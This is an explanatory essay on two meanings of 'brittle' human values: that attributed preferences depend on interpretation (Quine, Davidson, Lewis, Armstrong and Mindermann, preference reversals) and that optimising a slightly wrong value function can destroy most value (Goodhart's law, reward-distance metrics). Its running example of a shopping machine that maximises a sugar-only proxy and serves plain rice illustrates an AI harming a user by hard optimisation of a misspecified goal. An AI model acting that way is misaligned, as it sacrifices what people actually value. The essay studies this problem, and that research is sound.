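# Two meanings of "brittle" human values: dependence on interpretation and fragility under misspecification

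## The two claims and how to state them exactly

Writers on artificial intelligence and welfare economics often call human values brittle, meaning one of two things. Some mean that the preferences we attribute to a person depend heavily on how we choose to interpret her behavior. Others mean that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong description of human values would leave people with very little of what they value.

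Suppose a woman says she wants to eat less sugar but buys cake most evenings. She asks a machine to order her food, and its designer has to give it a goal. He needs to know which preferences she has, given that her words and her purchases conflict. He also needs to know how badly she would eat if his list of her preferences were slightly wrong. He could answer either question without knowing the answer to the other.

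### Attributing preferences

A value function $V$ gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Nobody observes $V$ directly, so the designer works from evidence $E$, such as receipts, remarks, and the time of day at which she shops. To get from $E$ to a value function, he must decide what counts as an option, which acts are mistakes, and which statements to take seriously. A complete set of such decisions is an interpretation $I$, and applying it to the evidence yields an attributed value function $V_I$.

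Under interpretation $I$, she wants cake, because she buys it knowing how it tastes and what it does to her, and her remark about sugar is only conventional talk. $V_I$ therefore ranks cake at the top. Under interpretation $J$, the remark states her aim and the purchases are lapses she makes when she is tired at the end of the day, so $V_J$ ranks cake near the bottom.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this compactly in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function $R$ (the usual name for a value function in machine learning) and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behavior and contains all her biases. A pair fits her observed behavior $\pi$ whenever $p(R) = \pi$. Her receipts fit a eward for cake paired with a competent planner, but they also fit a reward for fruit paired with a planner that gives in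 to temptation every evening. Choosing between these pairs requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a mistake or a goal. They prove that observing behavior cannot supply these assumptions.

Interpretive instability is then the claim that there are admissible interpretations $I$ and $J$ of the same evidence for which $V_I$ and $V_J$ rank outcomes very differently. If every interpretation were admissible, the claim would be trivially true, because one could always interpret a person as trying, and failing, to do the opposite of what she does. Anyone who makes the claim therefore needs to explain which interpretations a sensible person could defend.

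"Very differently" can become a number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the inference of reward functions from behaviour, and they define the diameter of a set of reward functions as the largest distance between any two members. Borrowing the idea, with $d$ for the distance, we can measure instability by

$$D = \sup\{\,d(V_I, V_J) : I, J \text{ admissible}\,\}.$$

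This extends Skalse and Abate's definition, which takes the set of reward functions that are indistinguishable under one fixed model of behaviour, whereas $I$ and $J$ may use different models. They also use "misspecification" in a different sense, to mean a fault in the interpretation: a wrong model of how conduct reflects value, as when the machine assumes she buys what she wants but she actually buys whatever is nearest the till. Below, misspecification means a wrong value function, however the designer came by it.

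### Proxies, loss and optimisation

Suppose now that $J$ is right and the designer knows it. She wants less sugar and a dinner worth eating, but he forgets the dinner and writes a value function, $V'$, that covers only the sugar. The machine will optimise this proxy in place of $V$. Say the catalogue offers four weekly menus.

| Menu | Value to her, $V$ | Proxy, $V'$ (low sugar only) |
|---|---|---|
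| Good dinners, fruit afterwards | 10 | 7 |
| Good dinners, no dessert | 8 | 8 |
| Good dinners, cake afterwards | 2 | 2 |
| Plain boiled rice every evening | 0 | 10 |

The machine orders rice. Write $x_V$ for the feasible outcome that scores highest by $V$, and $x_{V'}$ for the one that scores highest by $V'$. The loss from optimising $V'$, measured by the standard $V$, is

$$L(V'; V) = V(x_V) - V(x_{V'}).$$

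Here the loss is $10 - 0 = 10$. Armstrong and Mindermann call the same difference regret, but define it over policies (rules for acting) instead of single outcomes. Value functions have no natural unit, so the loss is meaningful only relative to the difference between the best and worst feasible outcomes. That difference is also 10, so she has lost as much as she could. If the catalogue had not contained plain rice, the same faulty list would have led to dinner without dessert, at a loss of 2. The size of the loss therefore depends on what is feasible as well as on the error.

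It also depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects for outcomes that score high on its value function. If the machine picks at random from all four menus, she gets an average value of 5. If it picks at random from the three that score best on the proxy, she gets 6, so a little optimisation pressure helps her even though the proxy is wrong. She gets 4 if it picks from the top two, and 0 if it always picks the top one.

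Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) state this in general terms in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They write $\Omega_k(g,p)$ for the probability distribution over outcomes that results when an agent with optimising power $k$ pursues a value function $g$ from a starting distribution $p$. At $k = 0$ the distribution is still $p$. As $k$ rises, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on outcomes where $g$ is close to its highest possible value. One example, for a finite set of outcomes, multiplies the starting probability of each outcome $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. They call a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser of this kind, the expected true value is at most $\eta$ in the limit. The gap between the best possible true value and $\eta$ is therefore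 the least that people would lose, although Cross and colleagues call it the "maximum regret".

The decline from 6 to 0 is an instance of Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy and distinguishes two harmful cases. In the weak case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum as the proxy increases. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines the strong regime as any in which optimizing the proxy further lowers the expected goal. The rice machine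 is a strong case under both definitions. Fragility is a claim about how much is lost when the measure diverges from the goal, which the familiar form of the law does not specify.

### Which errors, and how small

Fragility under misspecification is the claim that, for a fixed standard $V$, a proxy $V'$ at a small distance from $V$ gives a large loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) introduced this use of the word. The definition needs a distance measure to give "small" a meaning, and it needs to specify whether "a proxy" means some proxy, most proxies, or the kind people typically produce.

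The obvious measure of distance, the numerical gap between the two functions, is unsuitable. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, dividing her $V$ by a thousand gives fruit a score of 0.01 and rice a score of 0. This scaled function and its negative never differ by more than 0.02, but a machine that maximised the negative would serve rice.

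Cross and colleagues instead measure how often a proxy disagrees with the true function. In one of their models, a proxy is good enough if the two differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$ on outcomes drawn from some sampling distribution. This definition is attractive because it resembles testing. But an error can count as small because it is rare in the sample, even though it may affect the outcome that a strong optimiser will seek out.

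Informal statements of fragility tend to measure the error in a specification by the share of values it leaves out. A page on the community forum LessWrong compares this to dialing a telephone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. The same page distinguishes fragility from complexity of value, the thesis that no short set of rules captures what people care about. The telephone example supports this distinction, because a telephone number is short but fails if one digit is wrong.

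The measure that Skalse and colleagues propose behaves quite differently, because they built it to track loss. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R_1$. If the proxy $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the given environment, which their theory takes to be finite. A small enough distance therefore guarantees a small share of the possible loss. An earlier distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call EPIC, also comes with a bound on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does, though Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no such guarantee once regret is scaled by the range between the best and worst policies.

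With a distance of this kind, the claim that an arbitrarily small error can cause a large loss is false by definition. I don't think this refutes fragility, because the question then becomes whether the errors that designers and training processes make are small by that measure. The designer's error of omitting everything except sugar was plainly not small.

The other gap concerns how many errors cause a large loss. Some errors are harmless. Adding one point to all of her scores, for example, changes $V$ but causes her no loss. Yudkowsky's essay also allows for errors that are not ruinous ("Not every single blow will shatter all value"). The weakest useful version of the claim is existential, meaning that at least one proxy within a distance $\delta$ of $V$ has a large loss. Cross and colleagues prove results of this type, and they acknowledge that the ruinous proxy in one of their proofs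 is not a natural one. A designer deciding whether to switch the machine on needs something stronger, namely the probability of a large loss when $V'$ comes from the distribution of errors his own process tends to make. Cross and colleagues note that their model contains no such distribution. It would differ between a designer who forgets items altogether and one who remembers everything but misjudges the trade-offs.

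| | Interpretive instability | Fragility under misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The interpretation of the evidence | The value function that the machine optimises |
| What stays fixed | The evidence about the person | The standard $V$ and the feasible outcomes |
| Does it need optimisation? | No. $V_I$ and $V_J$ differ even if nobody acts on either | Yes. A wrong list in a drawer costs nothing |
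| What would count against it | Defensible interpretations, worked out separately, arrive at nearly the same ranking | Proxies with realistic errors keep most of the value by $V$ under strong optimisation |

Evidence in one column need not bear on the other, and a later section argues that neither claim implies the other.

### Ignorance and indeterminacy

When $V_I$ and $V_J$ disagree, there may be a fact about what she values that the designer does not know (ignorance), or there may be no fact that settles the disagreement (indeterminacy). Interpretive instability is compatible with both, so the term covers two different claims.

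An example from Armstrong and Mindermann fits ignorance well. Alice, playing poker against Bob, calls instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Her call fits both. But suppose we could inspect the procedure she follows. In one version she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half; in the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below. Then there was an answer all along, and her action merely failed to reveal it. (This assumes we can tell what the parts of her procedure stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled code.)

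*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, over healthy ones, such as apples. The time of day when they chose seems a poor reason to eat something different a week later, so something seems irrational. But it doesn't follow that the apple was the correct choice, or that the Mars bar was.

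Many behavioural economists treat such cases as ignorance. They assume that the person has latent preferences that are stable across contexts but concealed by errors of reasoning, and they try to reconstruct what she would have chosen without the errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and doubt that there is always a latent preference to recover. They imagine giving an ordinary man, Joe, perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the position of the cream cake on a cafeteria counter would still affect his choice. If it would, his preference depends on where the cake is even after his errors are removed. Sunstein and Thaler's programme of nudging people towards better choices relies on purification, yet they wrote that the true preferences of such cafeteria customers "do not formally exist". Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the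 Econ above?*, replies that purification does not require a perfectly rational agent inside the person if rationality is understood as structural rather than procedural.

The answer can also vary from case to case. There is no objective ranking of apples and cake, but price gives one for tariffs on identical electricity, so Infante and colleagues accept that a household which pays more than it needs to has made a mistake.

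The difference also affects whether the loss is defined. Under ignorance, a true $V$ exists, and a designer who adopts the wrong interpretation $I$ causes a definite loss $L(V_I; V)$, whether or not he can calculate it. Under indeterminacy, the loss is undefined until somebody supplies a standard. The machine wrongs her by sending fruit if the standard is $V_I$ and by sending cake if it is $V_J$, and no further fact makes either loss the real one.

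## How the same conduct can be read as different preferences

Philosophers first met this problem in the study of language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever understood. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would use the word on the same occasions if it meant those parts instead. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask, he needs the native word for "same", and if he translates that word as "belongs with", the answers also fit the reading about parts. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could conflict even though each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

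Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) extended the problem from words to beliefs. His interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true. In an example Davidson gave a year later, a two-masted boat called a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. Either he has misjudged where the mast stands, or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) concludes that an interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs at the same time, and draws a parallel with decision theory, in which a person's choices depend on both what she believes and what she wants.

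### Why belief and desire come as a pair

A woman who buys cake most evenings may want pleasure and believe, correctly, that cake will give it to her. Or she may want to be healthy and believe, wrongly, that cake is good for her. Both readings fit her purchases, because we can attribute a different desire to her if we also change the belief. But they lead to different results when a well-informed machine shops for her, because it combines the desire we attribute to her with its own beliefs. It sends cake if we think she wants pleasure and fruit if we think she wants to be healthy.

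In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how far the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what he believes, desires and means. He is asking what makes an interpretation correct, so he lets an imaginary interpreter know every physical fact, including how Karl would behave in circumstances that never arise. One constraint on the interpretation, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In decision theory, this means that his actual behaviour should have at least as much expected utility as any alternative.

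Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) why this kind of constraint is too weak on its own. He represents a person by a probability distribution $C$ over possible worlds, which describes how she forms beliefs from evidence, and a function $V$ that scores each world by her basic values. The pair fits her if, whatever evidence she received, she would do something that ranks at least as high as any alternative according to $C$ and $V$. We can group together the worlds in which she has the same evidence and behaves the same way. Fit depends only on the total probability of each group and the expected value of $V$ within it, so we can exchange both the probabilities and the values of worlds in the same group without affecting the fit.

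For example, take two worlds that differ only in what happens to some islanders she will never hear of.

| World | Reasonable reading | Perverse reading |
|---|---|---|
| The islanders thrive | probability 0.09, value 10 | probability 0.01, value 0 |
| The islanders suffer | probability 0.01, value 0 | probability 0.09, value 10 |

On either reading, the pair of worlds has a total probability of 0.10 and an expected value of 9. On the perverse reading, she wants the islanders to suffer and thinks that they probably do, yet this reading predicts exactly the same behaviour. Lewis admits that his model leaves out a great deal, including intentions and changes in basic values. He conjectures that a fuller model would still allow such swaps.

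A different gap appears in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, on which both Lewis and Davidson drew. As *Radical interpretation and decision theory* explains, preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's axioms fix only the product of each proposition's probability and its utility. Given probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$, with a tautology at utility 0, one can set

$$q(X) = p(X)\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u(X)\big), \qquad v(X) = \frac{u(X)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u(X)},$$

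provided that the factor in brackets stays positive. The products do not change, and neither does the order in which she ranks propositions.

| Proposition | $p$ | $u$ | $q$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It snows tomorrow | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| She gets the job | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Under $p$ she thinks snow is more likely than the job, and under $q$ she thinks it is less likely. She prefers the job to snow either way, so this freedom is milder than the one in Lewis's swap. It still matters to anyone who acts for her with better information. Suppose a machine can give her either snow for certain or a one-in-four chance of the job, where missing the job is worth 0. The chance of the job is worth more than snow under $u$ (0.25 versus 0.20) but less under $v$ (0.17 versus 0.18).

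Stronger axioms would remove the gap. Leonard Savage's theory, for example, fixes a single probability function, but it requires the person to have preferences about acts that could not exist, such as one with the same consequence whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. No interpreter could observe someone choosing such an act. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis and argues that critics often misunderstand the role such theorems play in Lewis's view. On Elliott's account, Lewis did not expect fit alone to settle the interpretation and looked elsewhere for the remaining constraints.

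### What narrows the choice

Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as largely consistent and largely right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpretation was impossible otherwise. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes*, Davidson held that it makes sense to attribute a belief to someone only against a background of many others. Your companion can be wrong about the yawl only if he is right about boats, masts and much else. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, replied that if interpretation guaranteed mostly true beliefs, sceptical worries about the external world could not arise, which he took to be absurd.

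Under Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs we would have had with his evidence and training, including the mistakes we would have made. Karl's desires should come from basic values approximately like ours, though his specific tastes may differ, and he may have learned to like raw eel. In his later paper, Lewis adds a presumption in favour of natural contents. An interpreter should credit someone with a desire to live long before crediting her with a desire to live long unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Elliott quotes another of Lewis's examples, a basic craving for a saucer of mud, which would be unintelligible by the standards of ordinary psychology.

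These principles rule out the readings on which the woman wants distant islanders to suffer or buys cake to make herself ill. They don't settle whether she simply likes cake or means to give it up and lapses every evening, because most of us know people of both kinds. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person differently. It is also unsettled how much naturalness can help, since Williams (2005) argues that Lewis's use of it to fix the meanings of words has severe limitations.

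Lewis was optimistic, within limits. He accepted that indeterminacy arises when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several strike different balances between them, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, she would have proved that we had not yet found all the constraints. That is a statement of policy, and even if it were right, it could not reassure the designer of a shopping machine, because the cake case is of the same kind as the thief's. One reading has to discount the woman's remarks, and the other has to discount her purchases.

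Further facts about other people can help. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, argues that we should interpret a person by the scheme that works best for her kind. He gives the example of a defective calculator. Even if one of its hardware states no longer has its usual effects, we still read that state as a stored number, because it is one in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, if a state of the woman's brain works as an intention to eat less in nearly everyone who has it, it may be such an intention in her, even if it never stops her buying cake. Where equally good schemes still conflict, Lewis says that her attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. He says we can then attribute to her either only the attitudes that all the schemes assign or every attitude that any of them assigns.

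Daniel Dennett was more willing to accept rival readings. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. A short description may get some details wrong, and its user treats those details as noise. Two interpreters can therefore find different patterns in one person's conduct, each dismissing as noise some of what the other explains. Their predictions may differ, and each interpreter may sometimes be wrong. Dennett thought there need not be a deeper fact about which of them had found the person's real beliefs.

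### Maurice and the individuation of options

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees about what the person is choosing between. John Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) questions this. It examines the view that no single preference is irrational, though some combinations are. The standard example is a violation of transitivity, as when someone prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but $C$ to $A$.

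Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out and criticises a case from Broome in which a character named Maurice seems to have cyclic preferences. When offered two options at a time, Maurice chooses home over Rome, Rome over a mountaineering trip, and mountaineering over home. No value function can represent these choices, since it would need $V(H) > V(R) > V(M) > V(H)$.

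Maurice denies that he is inconsistent. Staying at home when he could have gone climbing would look cowardly, he says, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains looks cultured. For him, then, staying at home after turning down Rome, $H_r$, differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains, $H_m$. With four options, his preferences are

$$H_r > R > M > H_m,$$

and the cycle has gone. His conduct is exactly what it was before. Whether he contradicts himself depends on whether $H_r$ and $H_m$ are one option or two.

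Redescription of this kind is often right. Mamou recalls Amartya Sen's guest, who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple when the only alternative is the big one. She is leaving the better fruit for her host, and nobody would call her irrational. Broome worries that the same kind of redescription can excuse anyone's choices. If every option is labeled with the alternative turned down to take it, three pairwise choices involve six options instead of three. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in two comparisons, and now none does, so the requirement is empty. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

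Broome considers two ways to stop it. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction, but requires indifference between outcomes whose differences give no reason for a preference. Either way, we can call Maurice inconsistent only if we hold that avoiding the appearance of cowardice is not a good reason to climb a mountain. Broome argues that the moderate Humean can't say this, because she is committed to not calling any single preference irrational. Without some such limit, her consistency requirement doesn't rule out anything a person might do.

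James Dreier proposed also asking Maurice whether he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome ($H_r$) to going mountaineering. If he does, his special concern about the mountains is genuine and his choices are consistent. Nobody could offer him this choice, because $H_r$ exists only where Rome is the alternative, so the evidence would have to be what he says. Mamou objects that the test splits only the option of staying at home. She imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. Mauricette loves skiing and Rome, but she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so Rome is the option that needs splitting in her case. Mamou argues that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate.

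More evidence can also separate readings. For example, offering each of the two characters all three holidays at once could distinguish the readings, if the special concern depends only on whether the relevant alternative is available.

| Options on offer | Maurice (fears looking cowardly) | Mauricette (homesick in Rome) |
|---|---|---|
| Home, Rome | Home | Home |
| Rome, mountains | Rome | Rome |
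| Mountains, home | Mountains | Mountains |
| All three | Rome | Mountains |

When all three options are available, Maurice cannot stay at home without turning down the mountains, so Rome is his best option. Mauricette cannot go to Rome without passing up home, so she goes skiing. A travel agent who had seen only their pairwise choices could not tell them apart, but could do so after seeing what each chose from all three. Broome's question of whether fear of looking cowardly is a reason worth respecting would remain open.

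### Preference reversals

Maurice is imaginary, but psychologists can produce similar conflicts in a laboratory. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. The students chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet on its own. Many of them chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

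The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to show that the effect had no relevance to economics. In one of their pairs, the safer bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning \$4 and one chance of losing \$1. The long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning \$16 and 25 of losing \$1.50. Both are worth about \$3.85 on average. Grether and Plott controlled for many possible explanations, and to test whether weak incentives were responsible, they paid one group according to its answers. In that group, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% in the unpaid group. Paid participants who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only about 13% of the time, so random carelessness cannot explain the pattern. Grether and Plott admitted that, taken at face value, the results suggested that no optimisation of any kind lies behind even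 simple choices.

These answers could still be read in several ways. The students might have had cyclical preferences. They might have valued the bets differently when asked for a price. Or they might have had a stable ranking of the bets and stated reversed prices because of the payment scheme. Economists showed in the 1980s that this could happen under the scheme Grether and Plott used if a person broke one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

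Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) designed an experiment to separate these readings. They added a fixed sum of cash to each pair of bets and asked people to choose between the cash and each bet. Suppose the cash is \$4, and someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at \$3.50 and the long shot at \$6. If she takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she instead takes the cash over the long shot, her choices are consistent, but her \$6 price for the long shot conflicts with them.

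| What the choices revealed | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Cyclical choices | 10.0% |
| Long shot priced too high relative to choice | 65.5% |
| Safer bet priced too low relative to choice | 6.1% |
| Both pricing discrepancies | 18.4% |

The shares refer to reversals in which the cash fell between the two prices. Tversky and his colleagues also tried a payment scheme in which the prices only showed which bet the person ranked higher, so the earlier objection no longer applied, but the reversals persisted. Their explanation was that people give more weight to the dollar prize when a question is about dollars.

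So most of these people valued the bets differently when choosing and when pricing. This is psychological instability, because the person's own evaluation changes with the question. Interpretive instability, as defined in the first section, means that the same evidence supports different attributions. The experiment reduced interpretive instability by nearly eliminating two readings, but it did not settle which of the two valuations was mistaken, if either was. "Priced too high" means too high relative to choice, and one could equally say that the person undervalued the long shot when choosing. An interpreter needs a view about which kind of answer should be authoritative to decide which one shows what the person wants, or whether she has two preferences and no third one behind them.

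Either kind of instability can occur without the other. If everyone agreed that a woman wants the safer bet when she chooses between two bets and the long shot when she prices them, her preferences would vary with the question while the interpretation stayed fixed. The conduct of someone with perfectly regular habits may still be open to several interpretations, and Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-and-reward theorem applies to that person too.

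### Choices, mistakes and purification

Welfare economists need a way to judge such cases because they evaluate policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed one that makes no claims about what people really want. On their main definition, $x$ is better than $y$ for someone if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is also available. If a worker would order an apple in the morning and a Mars bar in the late afternoon, neither is better for her by this definition, so the economist doesn't rank them.

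The rule also eliminates cycles. Suppose Maurice picks Rome when offered all three holidays. Because he chose Rome when home was available, the rule no longer ranks home above Rome, even though he chose home when offered only those two. Rome still ranks above the mountains, and the mountains above home. A person offered the full set must pick something, and any choice removes one of the rankings that form the cycle. Like the more cautious of Lewis's two proposals for indeterminate attitudes, the method keeps only what is consistent across the evidence.

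This approach gives no guidance where choices conflict, which is where people most want advice. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the economist to discard some choices, for example when psychological evidence shows that the person misunderstood what was on offer. If she took the peanut cake believing that it contained no nuts, few would object to discarding that choice. A choice she makes when tired in the late afternoon is harder to classify. She knows what a Mars bar is, so someone has to decide whether wanting one when tired is a mistake.

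Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to preference purification on the grounds that there may be no latent preference beneath the errors, and their objection bears on this step. Bernheim and Rangel can partly answer it, because their rule only removes a choice from the evidence and does not require them to work out what the person would have chosen instead. The objection is stronger against economists who replace the choice with the one they think the person would have made.

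Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001), for instance, proposed correcting patients' answers for the known ways in which people misjudge risk. Imagine a patient who says that she would accept an operation for her bad knee only if it had at least a 90% chance of restoring full health, with death as the alternative. Score death at 0 and full health at 1. Taken literally, her answer puts life with the bad knee at 0.90. But people tend to treat a 90% chance as if it were smaller, and on a curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 it gets a weight of about 0.71. If that weighting is an error, her answer puts life with the knee at 0.71. (Bleichrodt and his colleagues also correct for loss aversion, which this example leaves out.)

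Now a surgeon offers her an operation with an 80% chance of success. Under the literal reading she should decline, because 0.80 is less than 0.90, but under the corrected reading she should accept, although she has just said that she would refuse. She would give the surgeon the same answer whether her caution about the 20% chance of failure is a distortion or comes from caring more about not dying than an average of outcomes can express. The correction helps her in the first case but overrides what she wants in the second.

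### Feeds ranked by engagement and by stated preference

Social media companies make a choice of this kind when they decide how to rank posts. They can treat clicks, replies and time spent as evidence of what users want, or they can rely on what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. About 800 users installed a browser extension that collected roughly ten tweets from the top of each user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked largely by predicted engagement. It also collected about ten of the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see it, without being told which timeline it came from.

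Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets that the algorithm selected less, by 0.18. Of those political tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 38%. The two interpretations therefore give nearly the same result for the average tweet but different results for political tweets, so a platform that checked only overall satisfaction would miss most of the difference.

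The study does not establish which reading is correct. A user who replies to an infuriating post may want the argument and be embarrassed to admit it in a survey, or she may regret the reply as soon as she sends it. Researchers could separate these cases by following some users for longer, for example by letting them turn off the angry posts and recording whether they turn them back on. But someone would still have to decide whether turning them back on was a considered choice or a relapse.

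Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by re-ranking the collected tweets by what each user said she wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents. It may also have shown users more of what they already agreed with, since people tended to rate tweets from their own side more highly.

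## The proof that behaviour alone does not fix a person's preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a machine could infer about a person's preferences from her complete policy $\pi$, meaning the action she takes in every state she could be in. Observing her for longer would not help, because the machine can already predict each action correctly. It is also given a correct model of how the world responds to each action, but not her planner $p$ or her reward function $R$, which here scores every action in every state between −1 and 1. As before, a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

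The first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, take the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so that $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. A person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless we first restrict the planners.

### One shopper and four machines

Suppose the woman who buys cake has only two states, morning and evening, and two actions, buying fruit and buying cake. She buys fruit in the morning and cake in the evening. Let $R$ give 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to the other.

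| | $R$ | $-R$ | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the morning | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake in the morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit in the evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake in the evening | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Given $R$, it buys fruit in the morning and cake in the evening. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so given $-R$ it makes the same two purchases. An indifferent planner outputs her policy without using the reward function, so it fits even if she values nothing. All three pairs of planner and reward function match her behaviour perfectly.

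Suppose a machine does her shopping by maximising the reward function from one of these pairs. With $R$, it repeats her purchases. With $-R$, it sends cake in the morning and fruit in the evening, because under that pair every choice she makes is wrong. With zero reward, all deliveries score the same, so it may send anything or nothing.

Most people would interpret her purchases differently. They might say she wants fruit at both times but gives in when she is tired. This is a fourth compatible pair, with a reward of 1 for fruit in either state and a planner that maximises reward in the morning and minimises it in the evening. In that case, the machine should send fruit both times. If she loves cake but denies herself in the morning out of guilt, it should send cake both times. With two states and two actions, the machine has only four possible policies, and each is best for her under some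 interpretation of the same purchases.

### Why more environments do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, already had a well-known problem of ambiguity. More than one reward function can explain what people do, even assuming that they act to maximise their expected reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the field with a branch of econometrics that has the same aim, assumption and problem.

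Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as a constant added to every reward. A more serious kind comes from what researchers call shaping. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, if $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the reward functions $r$ and

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

produce the same optimal behaviour, where $s'$ is the next state. No amount of data from the same environment can separate them.

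Suppose that $\beta = 0.9$ and the woman can have tea at home, worth 0.5, or go to a café and eat cake one step later. Under $r$, eating the cake is worth 1, so going is worth 0.9. Under $r'$, walking through the door is worth 0.9 and eating the cake is worth nothing, though leaving without eating costs her 1. (Here $\Phi$ is −1 in the café and 0 elsewhere.) She goes to the café in either case. But if one day the door leads to a closed room, she will stay at home under $r$ and still walk through the door under $r'$. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics removes this kind of ambiguity.

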